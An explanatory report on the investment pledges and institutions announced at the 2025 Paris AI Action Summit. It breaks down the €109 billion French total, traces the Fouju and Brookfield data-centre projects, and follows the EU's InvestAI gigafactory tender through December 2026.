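# Investment pledges and initiatives launched at the Paris AI Action Summit

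## What was announced in Paris and what the €109 billion consisted of

The AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series, after summits at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired it together. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. About sixty countries adopted the closing declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Much of the attention went to money because of Stargate, an American plan to build giant data centres for about $500 billion over four years. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had presented it in January 2025, as a committee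 of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, later noted. Macron wanted to respond with a French figure.

Four announcements from Paris concern investment or new institutions. They vary widely in size, and the two largest sums measure different things. In the second row, the EU uses "mobilise" for a total made up of public money plus the private money it is expected to attract.

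| Announcement | Sum | Who pays | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| French investment pledges | €109 billion | Companies and funds, many of them foreign, and a French public bank | Mainly data centres and computing power in France |
| InvestAI | €200 billion, to be mobilised | The EU and private investors | AI across the EU, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing sites |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch | Governments, foundations and companies | Data, tools and models for general benefit and open use |
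| Coalition for Sustainable AI | No fund | Members cover their own work | Reducing the environmental cost of AI |

### From a pledge to a running data centre

A pledge is a public statement of intent to invest. It may be backed by a signed contract, which the other party can enforce, or only by a press release, in which case the investor can usually withdraw with little penalty. Once the money has been spent, there is a building, or at least a construction site, to show for it.

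The Paris announcements ranged from statements of intent to finished projects. Fluidstack, a British company that rents out computing power for AI, signed a memorandum of understanding with two French ministers for a planned supercomputer, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. Such a memorandum normally records an intention and doesn't oblige anyone to pay. Equinix, an American data-centre operator, opened a finished €350 million site at Meudon, outside Paris, as the summit began.

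The stages of delivery used below run as follows:

- Announced: the investor has named a sum or a project in public.
- Site or recipient named: it is known where the money will go.
- Permitted or legally founded: the authorities have approved the building, or the new body exists in law.
- Contracted: the parties have signed binding agreements for finance, power, construction or equipment.
- Under construction.
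- Operating.

The order can vary slightly, since a developer may sign for electricity before it has a building permit. *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025) estimates that setting up a data centre in France took at least five years in early 2025, and attributes this to administrative procedures, lawsuits and slow grid connections. A project from the summit that had no running servers in December 2026 was therefore not late by French standards, though one that still had no site is harder to excuse.

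Official progress counts blur these stages. Ten months after the summit, the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, or more than four fifths, according to the newspaper La Tribune, cited in Lahaye's *Follow the money* (2026). In January 2026, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), from the Ministère délégué chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, put the power that developers were seeking at 28.6 gigawatts (GW). Of this, 5.8 GW, or a fifth, had both a secured site and commitments for a grid connection. The two counts do not cover the same set of projects, since the ministry's meeting also included investors from Choose France, the government's yearly business summit. Still, the electricity figure is the better guide to how much could be built, because a data centre cannot open without a grid connection.

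The ministry also reported that more than 75% of the 13 sponsors behind the big announcements had secured a site or were securing one. On the scale above, most were therefore at or near the second stage a year after the announcements.

### Taking the €109 billion apart

In his speech at the end of the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron described the €109 billion as private investment, both foreign and French. He promoted France to investors mainly on its electricity supply. The country gets most of its power from nuclear plants and exported about 90 terawatt-hours in 2024, so he argued that data centres could simply plug in. The state had also identified 35 sites for them, some with room for a gigawatt, according to *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a brochure produced for the summit by Business France,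 the government's investment agency.

According to the French Foreign Ministry (2025), all the Choose France summits since 2018 had produced 178 announcements worth €46.9 billion. The €109 billion announced in Paris was more than twice that total.

Gabriel Stargardter of Reuters listed the main pledges, drawing on the Élysée (the president's office) and the companies. His list covers much of the €109 billion, but not all of it. The largest pledge by far was for a data-centre project with money from the United Arab Emirates, worth €30–50 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). Next came Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, with €20 billion to be invested by 2030, according to AFP's *Canada's Brookfield to pour EUR20 bn into French AI infrastructure* (2025). BeBeez reported that about €15 billion of this was for data centres.

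McKay's *France Announces €109 Billion AI Investment Package to Compete with US* also includes €10 billion from Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Capacity's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* adds €3 billion from the French telecoms group Iliad. The table lists all the sums, with Apollo's $5 billion converted at the exchange rate Reuters used that day.

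| Investor | Low, € billion | High, € billion | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 30 | 50 | Data centre of 1 GW |
| Brookfield | 20 | 20 | By 2030 |
| Fluidstack | 10 | 10 | First phase of a supercomputer |
| Bpifrance | 10 | 10 | Public bank |
| Digital Realty | 6 | 6 | "Could reach" this sum; Paris and Marseille |
| Apollo | 4.85 | 4.85 | First tranche, energy for AI |
| Iliad | 3 | 3 | AI infrastructure |
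| Amazon | 1.2 | 1.2 | Part of a €6 billion plan to 2031 |
| Equinix | 0.63 | 0.75 | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |
| Sum of named items | 85.7 | 105.8 | |
| Left over from €109 billion | 23.3 | 3.2 | |

How much of the €109 billion is unaccounted for depends almost entirely on the size of the Emirati pledge. If it is €50 billion, only about €3 billion remains, which a few smaller pledges could easily cover. The French AI company Mistral spoke of spending "billions of euros" on its own data centre without giving a figure, and the Swedish start-up Evroc also had plans. If the Emirati pledge is €30 billion, more than a fifth of the total has no named investor.

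The government probably counted the Emirati pledge at €50 billion, the top of its range. That is 46% of the €109 billion, and Petitjean (2026) writes that nearly half of the total was earmarked for the data centre that grew out of the pledge, at Fouju, south-east of Paris. If so, the total includes the most optimistic value for its most uncertain item, and a smaller Emirati investment would reduce the total by up to €20 billion.

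These totals are approximate. Bpifrance is a partner in the Fouju project, so some of its €10 billion may also be counted in the Emirati figure. Counting all of Amazon's plan, instead of only €1.2 billion of it, would raise the high total to €110.6 billion, above the announced €109 billion. Several combinations fit the announced figure, and the published items don't show which one the Élysée used.

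Some of the €109 billion had also been pledged before the summit, so the total does not measure new investment that the summit brought in. Amazon had pledged its €1.2 billion nine months earlier, at the Choose France summit of May 2024. In his speech, Macron used the word "confirmed" for the €109 billion, which is accurate for Amazon and could also apply to other commitments that investors had already made. A confirmed plan may well be worth more than a new one, since it has survived for some months.

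The €109 billion was also only partly private. Bpifrance belongs to the public sector, and MGX, the Emirati fund behind the Fouju project, is a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a state. Together they account for €60 billion, or 55% of the total, if the Emirati pledge is counted at its upper end, and 37% at its lower end. The label "private" is accurate only in the sense that most of the money was not to come from the French budget.

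The ninth Choose France summit, on 1 June 2026, produced €93 billion of announcements, according to Business France (2026), and Brookfield, MGX and Bpifrance were again among the investors. Adding that sum to the €109 billion without checking which projects appear in both could count some projects twice.

### "The same ratio" as Stargate

On the eve of the summit, Macron told a television interviewer that the €109 billion was for France what Stargate was for the United States. Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* quotes him as saying "it's the same ratio". The French sum came to $112 billion, 22% of Stargate's $500 billion.

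Relative to population, France's pledge was comparable to Stargate. According to figures in a TechCrunch article reposted by TechWorldBD, France has 68 million inhabitants, a fifth as many as the United States. A fifth of Stargate's $500 billion would be $100 billion, slightly less than France announced.

Macron said in his speech that the pledges and Stargate were equal if one compared the two countries "as a market", for which GDP is surely the better measure. Doan and colleagues put French GDP at about 10% of American GDP. A French Stargate in that proportion would cost $50 billion. The pledges were more than twice that, so Macron understated their relative size.

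His comparison is flawed because Stargate was one project by one group of companies, while the €109 billion combined separate projects by largely unconnected firms, including some that would have built in France anyway. An equivalent US figure would include the plans of every company that builds data centres in America. The big US cloud providers alone spent more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024, before Stargate, according to Doan and colleagues. That is about as much as France was promising over several years. The periods also differ. Stargate was to take four years, while BeBeez gives five for the French total and Amazon's plan runs to 2031. Spread evenly over five years, the French sum is about 18% of Stargate's yearly rate.

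Stargate was also only a pledge, and Doan and colleagues mention that it met with scepticism at the time. Fortune (2026) still described it as a $500 billion initiative in May. As SiliconANGLE pointed out, MGX had also promised money to Stargate, so the French answer to the American plan depended in good part on one of that plan's backers.

A more useful test is how much computing power France would need, and what that would cost. Doan, Levy and Storchan worked this out for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank, in a paper dated the day the summit opened. They started from a projection that American data centres would draw 56 GW for AI by 2028. As a minimum, they proposed, France should have 10% of that, in line with its share of American GDP, or about 5–6 GW. One gigawatt fitted with the coming generation of Nvidia chips would cost €40–50 billion. That led them to a French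 bill of €250–300 billion, well over twice what Macron had announced. (The summary of the English version, Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), has €200–250 billion, though its main text agrees with the French. Multiplying out the inputs gives anything from €200 billion to €300 billion.)

At those prices €109 billion buys between 2.2 and 2.7 GW, less than half the target. With Nvidia's older H100 chips, however, a gigawatt costs 15–23 billion by the paper's estimate. Five or six gigawatts would then cost between 75 and 138 billion, and the Paris pledges would fall in the middle of that range. France could have reached the target in electrical power with H100s, but with less computing per megawatt.

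The total is also a poor measure of computing power, because some projects seem to be priced with their chips and others without most of them. The Emirati project, at €30–50 billion for 1 GW, is priced roughly as a full data centre with chips. Other projects are much cheaper for their size. OpCore, a subsidiary of Iliad, later chose the site of a former power station at Montereau for a €4 billion data centre. In the announcement by EDF, the state electricity company, the minister for AI linked the project to the summit's goals. Lahaye gives its planned capacity as several hundred megawatts. At €40–50 billion per gigawatt, €4 billion would equip only 80 to 100 megawatts, so the sum must leave out most of the chips, which tenants would presumably bring.

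### The public money beside it

The Paris pledges were about a hundred times larger than the French state's own budget for the second phase of its national AI strategy, which it launched in 2018. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, found that the government had budgeted €1.055 billion for that phase, from 2023 to 2025, about a third less than it had announced in November 2021.

The state was slow to spend even this modest sum. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. The audit court reports a 35% rate of use, but this is the share of committed money that had been paid out. The share of the whole programme was 27%. The largest item, a set of nine university centres for AI research and training, shows how the delay arose. The government announced it in November 2021, cut its budget from €450 million to €360 million, and made the first commitments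 only in late 2024. By mid-2025 the centres had received €61 million.

A third phase of the strategy began with the summit. Several of its measures repeated earlier plans, as Amazon's €1.2 billion had. The court lists €100 million for cloud providers and €70 million for computing capacity, both already in an earlier cloud strategy, and €40 million for research chairs, carried over from the second phase. New items included €100 million for ambitious applied projects and €25 million for chips and related software. Of the €335 million for these five measures, €210 million was not new.

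The court's findings on the first phase are a reason for caution about the €109 billion. Ministers had also publicized how much private money the strategy would bring in during that phase. The auditors found that these figures changed from one announcement to the next and were not based on a rigorous method, and they could not establish a reliable figure for what private investors had actually paid.

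## The UAE and Brookfield data centres since the summit

The Emirati and Brookfield pledges together made up €50 billion to €70 billion of the €109 billion. By December 2026, the Emirati project had a site, permits for a first phase and a grid contract. Brookfield had named two sites in the north of France and raised its pledge by half.

### Fouju, from agreement to permits

The UAE made its pledge on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit, when Macron and the Emirati president announced an AI partnership between their countries, according to Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA*, a timeline from the group of communes that owns the land. At the Choose France summit in May 2025, the plan gained a developer, Campus AI, a joint venture of MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia.

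The partners chose a business park of roughly 70 hectares in Fouju, a village of about 650 people near Melun. In a January 2026 parliamentary exchange (Assemblée nationale, *Centre de données à Fouju*), a minister pointed out that the regional development plan had long marked this land for building. He described eleven data centres and a training centre, which may explain the twelve buildings reported elsewhere.

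The Fouju campus could draw up to 1.4 GW, far more than any earlier data centre around Paris. Marquet (2026), who has traced the industry's growth there, lists a 4 MW site from 1999 and a 130 MW campus from 2022. Fouju could draw more than ten times as much power as the 2022 campus.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 October – 23 November 2025 | Public consultation |
| 26 January 2026 | Fast-track contract for the grid connection |
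| 30 April – 30 May 2026 | Public inquiry, a legal condition for the permits |
| May – end of 2026 | Archaeological digs on 15 hectares |
| 1 June 2026 | Mistral becomes the first customer |
| 29 July 2026 | Environmental permits |
| 28 August 2026 | Building permit for phase one |
| September 2026 | Planned start of works |
| Early 2028 | Planned delivery of phase one |

Campus AI requested the autumn 2025 consultation, which the law did not require. Two independent overseers, Durand and Gillard (2025), reported on it in *Bilan de la concertation*. Turnout was moderate, with 135 people at the opening meeting and 85 at the last. Most participants agreed that France needed digital independence, but they disagreed about whether a project with mostly foreign shareholders would provide it. Some worried that no future user of the buildings had made a firm commitment.

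The grid contract was probably the most valuable step. RTE, which runs the French high-voltage network, has a faster procedure for very large sites that connect directly to its 400,000-volt lines, and Fouju qualified. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans* that operators in the most congested areas elsewhere in the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection. That is longer than permitting and construction take. Fouju's schedule leaves about two years between the contract and the first delivery.

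The July and August permits from the prefect, who represents the state locally, allow Campus AI's subsidiaries to operate only data centres 1, 2 and 4. The campus's other data centres will presumably need their own operating permits.

### Whether building has begun

In May 2026 Arnaud Bonnet, a Green member of parliament, told the government that construction had just started (Assemblée nationale, *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*). In early June Oladimeji (2026) wrote in *Brookfield Increases French Data Center Investment by €10 Billion* that the partners were "currently building" at Fouju. Both statements came about three months before the building permit, so they can refer at most to preparatory work.

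The local timeline lists September 2026 as the start of phase one, but its overview dates the phase-one works to 2027–2028. Archaeologists were due to stay until the end of 2026, though their digs cover about a fifth of the site, so builders could have started elsewhere. The safest description for December 2026 is that phase one had its permits and first contracts, with full construction to follow in 2027.

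Opponents are trying to stop it in court. On 9 October a columnist hostile to them counted five appeals, four of them new, in Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir, le paradoxe énergétique du projet Mistral* (2026). By 30 November there were six, all from environmental groups, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in Le Monde. Under French law an appeal does not halt work unless the opponents also persuade a judge to suspend the permit. But lenders often wait for appeals to be resolved, so these could delay Campus AI even if all six fail.

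The environmental groups object to the backup generators, to small leaks of long-lasting pollutants from the cooling fluids, and to the site's heat, only part of which Campus AI would recover. Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre* gives the 613 generators a combined capacity of 4.6 GW, more than three times what the campus could draw, which makes little sense for a backup system. The figure probably measures the heat in the fuel they burn, as French permits usually do, and their electrical output would then be well under half of it.

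### The contracts against the €50 billion

The clearest sign of money committed so far is a June 2026 contract with the construction group Eiffage, worth more than €120 million, or about 0.24% of €50 billion. It covers roads, shared works and a substation that steps the voltage down from 400,000 to 33,000 volts, according to Eiffage's *Campus AI* (2026). By March 2026, Campus AI had also hired the inspection and engineering firm SOCOTEC (SOCOTEC, 2026).

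A share this small is normal before construction. Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and developers have good reason to order them late because new generations appear often. Eiffage's substation is also designed for the full 1.4 GW, which suggests the partners intend to build more than the first three data centres.

Mistral has secured up to 200 MW, or 14% of the campus's full capacity. If all the data centres are the same size, the three in phase one would have 350–380 MW between them, and Mistral could take more than half. At the campus's average cost of about €36 billion per gigawatt, 200 MW corresponds to roughly €7 billion of investment. The deal partly answers the worry about a lack of users, but Mistral is also a shareholder in Campus AI, so its custom is weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would be.

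By the same calculation, phase one accounts for €12.5–13.6 billion. The remaining €36 billion or more depends on later data centres, which had no operating permits or delivery date by the end of August 2026.

Even the €50 billion figure isn't settled. Compare the Cloud puts the project at €30 billion. Bonnet spoke of €40 billion from the Emirati fund, while his colleague Arnaud Saint-Martin, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, attributed the whole €50 billion to it. Estimates of the campus's electricity use also vary. The regional environmental authority expects it to consume around 850 MW, according to *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report in Terra Daily. The 1.4 GW figure is probably the most the connection can carry.

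In June 2026 Campus AI was already preparing to choose a second site, for about €7.5 billion, as Oladimeji reports.

### Brookfield's sites at Cambrai and Escaudain

Brookfield (2025) announced its €20 billion together with Macron on the morning the summit opened. Up to €15 billion was to go through Data4, a Paris-based data-centre developer that Brookfield owns. The other €5 billion was for related infrastructure, such as data transmission and power generation.

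Data4 already had plans for more than 500 MW in France and now aimed to triple that to about 1.5 GW by 2030, so a third of the target was not new. The €15 billion works out at €10 billion per gigawatt, or €15 billion per gigawatt if it covers only the added capacity. Either price is far too low to include the latest chips, so tenants would presumably bring those, as at Montereau.

In June 2026 Brookfield raised its pledge by €10 billion to €30 billion. By then it had two campuses in development in Hauts-de-France, the region north of Paris, and Data4 was to build and run both. One is at E-Valley, a business park in Cambrai, and the other, intended for AI, is at Escaudain. Mondaq's *The future of data centre in France* puts the Cambrai project at 1 GW, which would be two thirds of Data4's target for 2030. On this evidence, both campuses had reached the second stage of delivery, with a site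 named, and the larger pledge did not bring either closer to opening. Fouju had reached the same stage by the autumn of 2025.

Two smaller plans from Paris involved Mistral and Fluidstack. Mistral wanted its own computing cluster in Essonne, south of Paris, and by June 2026 it also had a share of the Fouju project. Fluidstack's supercomputer plan was based on its memorandum with the government. To reach the same stage as Fouju, Fluidstack would also need a grid contract, permits and a builder.

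### The other large total, from Choose France

The €93 billion from the Choose France summit of June 2026 consists mainly of a single new plan, though it is easy to confuse with the €109 billion because the totals are similar and data centres dominate both. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, pledged €75 billion of the later total, about 80%, for up to 5 GW. It was not among the main investors in the Paris announcement.

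Brookfield's €30 billion already contains the €20 billion from Paris, so anyone who adds it to the €109 billion counts €20 billion twice.

### Whether France has the electricity

The government's case for these projects begins with France's surplus of low-carbon electricity. In December 2025, RTE concluded that the country had entered a phase of overcapacity and saw no risk that data centres would take electricity from factories or transport. When Bonnet warned of power cuts, the energy minister, Maud Bregeon, replied that France would invest €100 billion in its grids by 2040 to handle the extra demand. Bonnet also accused the government of approving giant data centres without a plan to connect them, but he was wrong about Fouju, where Campus AI had signed with RTE four months earlier.

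The Shift Project, a French think tank that works on the move away from fossil fuels, disputes how long the surplus will last. Its *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), a note published on 26 November, accepts that France now produces more electricity than it uses. But the country also plans to electrify its cars, heating and industry, and the surplus could disappear by 2035. An annual surplus also doesn't guarantee that local power lines have spare capacity.

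Developers had reserved 5 GW of grid capacity at the end of 2024, 14 GW by November 2025 and nearly 21 GW by October 2026, according to the think tank's figures in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). If most of these projects go ahead, data centres would consume 80 terawatt-hours in 2035, which is close to France's total electricity exports in 2024 and twice what The Shift Project expects all electrified transport to need by then. In 2050 they would consume about 120 terawatt-hours, more than the expected consumption of all French industry.

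The high forecast for 2050, 120 terawatt-hours a year, is equivalent to an average load of 13.7 GW, or 65% of the capacity reserved. At Fouju, the expected load is about 61% of the maximum. The forecast therefore implies that developers will build nearly everything they have reserved, or that new projects will replace the ones that fail. That seems doubtful. L'Institut Paris Region, the region's planning agency, warns that phantom projects may be clogging RTE's queue, Loupia reports.

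Phantom projects make the forecast less reliable, but they support another of the think tank's complaints, because a reservation can hold up other users even if nobody builds the data centre. According to LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026), the think tank warns that these reservations now compete with industrial projects to cut emissions. The pressure is greatest around Paris, where the planning agency expects data centres to reach 6.5–8 GW by 2040 (Raby, 2026, *Les data centers pourraient mobiliser l’équivalent de huit réacteurs nucléaires en Île-de-France*). Fouju alone would account for about a fifth of that.

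RTE and The Shift Project disagree less about the next few years than it seems. The think tank also considers conflicts over electricity unlikely before 2035, provided that France builds renewables on schedule. Fouju's first phase should therefore have enough power when it opens in 2028. The case for approving another 20 GW of data centres based on today's surplus is much weaker, since they would still be running when the surplus may have gone.

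### Who would control the computing power

Ministers also defend Fouju on grounds of sovereignty, saying that France should not depend on other countries for its computing. Data on French soil comes under European law, as the minister told Saint-Martin in January. Bregeon added that it was hypocritical to refuse data centres at home while using those abroad. The Shift Project's own figures partly support her, since 60% of the electricity consumption behind French digital use involves data centres in other countries.

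However, data centres located in France are not necessarily under French control. According to the think tank, French companies hold only 9% of the reserved grid capacity, or less than 2 GW. Kloetzli (2026), in *Data centers en France*, cites a European Commission report forecasting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. At Fouju, most of the capital is foreign and the key chips come from Nvidia. Saint-Martin feared that American technology companies would rent the space. Durand and Gillard asked the developer to stop mixing security arguments with sovereignty arguments, and to explain how it would protect data from foreign laws.

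The sovereignty argument is sound for the part of the campus that Mistral uses, at most 14%, because a French AI developer would have large computing capacity close to home. For the rest, France would gain legal jurisdiction and tax revenue whoever the tenants are, but only some tenants would give it a say over how the computing power is used.

### Jobs, taxes and the village

The backers promise 300 to 500 jobs at Fouju, or one for every €100–167 million of the €50 billion investment. Employment is therefore a poor reason to want the campus, and local tax revenue is a better one. The village's yearly budget is €650,000, of which 90% goes on running costs, and the mayor expects the data centre to bring in millions of euros a year. He has talked of new pavements, a renovated school and help for people at home. He also notes that the site is 2.8 kilometres from the village and argues that other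 uses of the land would have brought more traffic.

Residents who oppose the campus fear years of construction work, new housing estates and the loss of the quiet they moved there for. FNE 77, the local environmental federation, says it accepts that France needs data centres but objects to one of this size. It is concerned about fumes from the generators, which operators must test regularly, and about "forever chemicals" from the 680 cooling units. About 100 people came to a protest picnic at the end of May, and the opposition has since grown into a citizens' coalition across the département. *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)* (Celnik, 2026) describes the coalition as part of a wave of protest that began in the United States. Celnik counts 80 data-centre projects in France, so other developers may well meet the same resistance.

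## InvestAI and the EU's AI gigafactories

The European Commission launched InvestAI at the summit on 11 February 2025, the day after Macron's speech about the €109 billion. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the plan would mobilise €200 billion for AI across the EU. By December 2026 its most concrete part was a tender for up to seven very large computing sites, called AI gigafactories, but no bidder had yet won any of them.

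### Whose money the €200 billion was

Three quarters of the total, €150 billion, was to come from "providers, investors and industry", as von der Leyen put it. The figure came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group that had presented itself in Paris the day before. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led the group, which more than 60 companies had joined. More than 20 investors had earmarked the €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years.

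Like many of the French pledges, the earmark was not an enforceable contract. The amount may also overlap with the French total, since a privately funded data centre in France could count towards both.

The Commission was to add the other €50 billion. It would initially redirect money from three existing EU programmes: Horizon Europe, which funds research; Digital Europe, which pays for the spread of digital technology; and InvestEU, which guarantees investments.

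The €200 billion included a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. The EU budget would carry part of the fund's risk to attract other investors. Von der Leyen compared the sites to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where scientists from many countries share equipment that none of them could afford alone. The comparison fits less well on ownership, because governments pay for CERN, while companies will own the gigafactories and sell most of the computing time.

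The EU already had a more CERN-like programme, its AI factories, which are smaller centres attached to public supercomputers. Quartz (2026) counts 19 of them. The EU and national governments split their cost equally, as the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood explains.

### From 76 proposals to a tender

In April 2025 the Commission asked companies whether they wanted to build a gigafactory. According to BeBeez, the Commission received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, and the respondents expected to buy at least three million chips. Three million chips would fill 30 sites of the planned size.

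In December Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, valued the proposals at more than €230 billion over three to five years, according to Awesome Capital's *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025). This exceeded InvestAI's total, but the proposals were non-binding. They averaged about €3 billion each, less than the €4–5 billion the EU now gives as the minimum cost of one gigafactory.

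Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported in December that the Commission had postponed the formal tender to early 2026. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lender, had just agreed to help turn the proposals into projects that investors could finance.

The EU also needed a legal basis for the gigafactories. In January 2026, the Council adopted Regulation 2026/150, which extended the tasks of EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputing, to include them. The regulation also gave EuroHPC a new quantum computing programme, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council paves way for the creation of AI gigafactories* (2026).

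The regulation allows the EU and the member states to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment directly, or to guarantee that they will buy computing time once a site is running. The tender of 30 July 2026 uses the guaranteed purchase. It offers up to €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from national governments, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion of private investment on top, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

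The €20 billion announced in Paris in 2025 was the size of the whole gigafactory fund, while the €20 billion in the tender is only the private share.

### What the EU offers the builders

The tender has one lot for medium-sized sites and another for large ones. The table gives the terms for each site, as set out in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). National governments must at least match the EU's purchases.

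| Terms per site | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU purchases, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Across all seven sites, the EU's purchases come to €1 billion in the first phase and up to €4 billion in the second. The €1 billion is firm, but the rest depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree on.

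After signing, a winning consortium has up to 18 months to install the first batch of chips, pass a technical audit and open its site. The public buyers start paying only after that, in instalments over five years. A group that signed in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028, with no EU payment before then. If the second-phase money arrives, the consortium has up to 12 months to expand to full size.

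This protects taxpayers, because the EU pays nothing for a site that never opens. But the consortium must finance the entire construction itself. The split into €10 billion of public and €20 billion of private money shows who ultimately pays, but gives little indication of who must raise the money first.

The EU also limits its purchases to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. That rule probably explains the size of the programme, since €5 billion is 17% of about €29 billion. A large site can therefore receive its full €1 billion from the EU only if its equipment costs at least €5.9 billion. A site built for the minimum of €4–5 billion would receive less.

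In Paris the Commission spoke of 100,000 chips of the latest generation, but the tender sets its minimums in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Newer chips each count as several H100s, so a builder can reach 100,000 equivalents with far fewer chips. EuroHPC does want the newest hardware, however, and will reward it when scoring the bids. For comparison, the EU's most powerful AI factory, the German supercomputer JUPITER, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

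The seven sites together need at least 930 MW of electricity at full size. Campus IA, the privately led project at Fouju, could draw 1.4 GW on its own.

### The missing bids

The tender was originally to close on 12 November 2026. In late October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The extension is better evidence that too few groups were ready than the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline, since bidders for large contracts tend to submit at the last moment.

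On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline again, to 4 February 2027, but only for medium-sized sites. It also discarded every draft and bid already in its system, for technical reasons, and asked the groups to submit again. The lot for large sites closed on 3 December.

There is no confirmed list of the bids for that lot. Several groups had announced plans beforehand:

- France: AION brings together the technology companies Artefact, Bull and Capgemini, the telecoms groups Iliad and Orange, Iliad's cloud business Scaleway, the electricity company EDF and the investment firm Ardian, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF joins alliance to support AI Gigafactory bid*.
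- France: ÆTHER, a second group, was negotiating over two sites near Strasbourg in July, as ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026) reported.
- Spain: Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the software company Multiverse Computing, the state technology agency SETT and the Catalan government are behind the bid described in Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).
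- Czech Republic: Bull signed a memorandum with the network operator ČRA, according to Boero (2026), in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*.
- Nordic and Baltic countries: Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports.

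The Nordic-Baltic group went public only 17 days before the large lot closed and had no location for its Swedish site, so it may well be aiming for the February deadline.

AION's plan is the most ambitious of those with published figures. Before the formal tender opened, the group proposed a 200 MW site for about $10 billion, with the equivalent of more than 288,000 H100 chips, according to The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn for one of the EU’s five planned AI*. That is nearly three times the minimum for a large site. The price seems realistic because, at $50 billion per gigawatt, it is close to what Doan and colleagues estimated for a data centre with new Nvidia chips.

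### Why bidders held back

The most obvious obstacle was national funding. A group cannot win unless a government matches the EU's purchases. Under the rules, member states should have submitted their commitments before the call opened, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. A number of states had done so by July, but in November EuroHPC postponed the medium lot because, it said, some governments still had to complete their budget procedures and commit funds.

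Money is tight in the two countries with known figures. France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That is enough to match the EU's first-phase purchases at one medium site, but only half of what a large one needs. AION could build its whole project in the medium lot, which has no upper size limit, but it would receive less from the EU. To compete in the large lot, it would need more money from France or a second country.

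Spain and Portugal had together committed €200 million, the amount for the first phase of a large site. Spain had secured another €50 million for the second phase, one sixteenth of what a large site could require. The two governments had not agreed on their joint bid six weeks before the December deadline, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).

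Bidders must also present a binding plan for reaching full size in the second phase, although four fifths of the EU's money for the seven sites isn't certain. A cautious lender would probably ignore the uncertain money and count only the firm purchases. For a large site, these total €400 million from the EU and national governments together, or 8–10% of the €4–5 billion minimum. For a medium site, the share is half as large. Customers would have to pay for nearly all the rest.

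The procedure put some companies off. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, had considered leading a bid but reportedly lost interest because the process was so long and complicated. Companies with enough money can build a data centre without going through it, and the Fouju project had its permits before the EU had chosen any gigafactories.

### What became of the €200 billion

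Seven sites at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion, which fits the €30 billion in the tender. That €30 billion is 15% of the €200 billion announced in Paris. In July, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) put the EU's firm share at about €1 billion, or 0.5% of the €200 billion.

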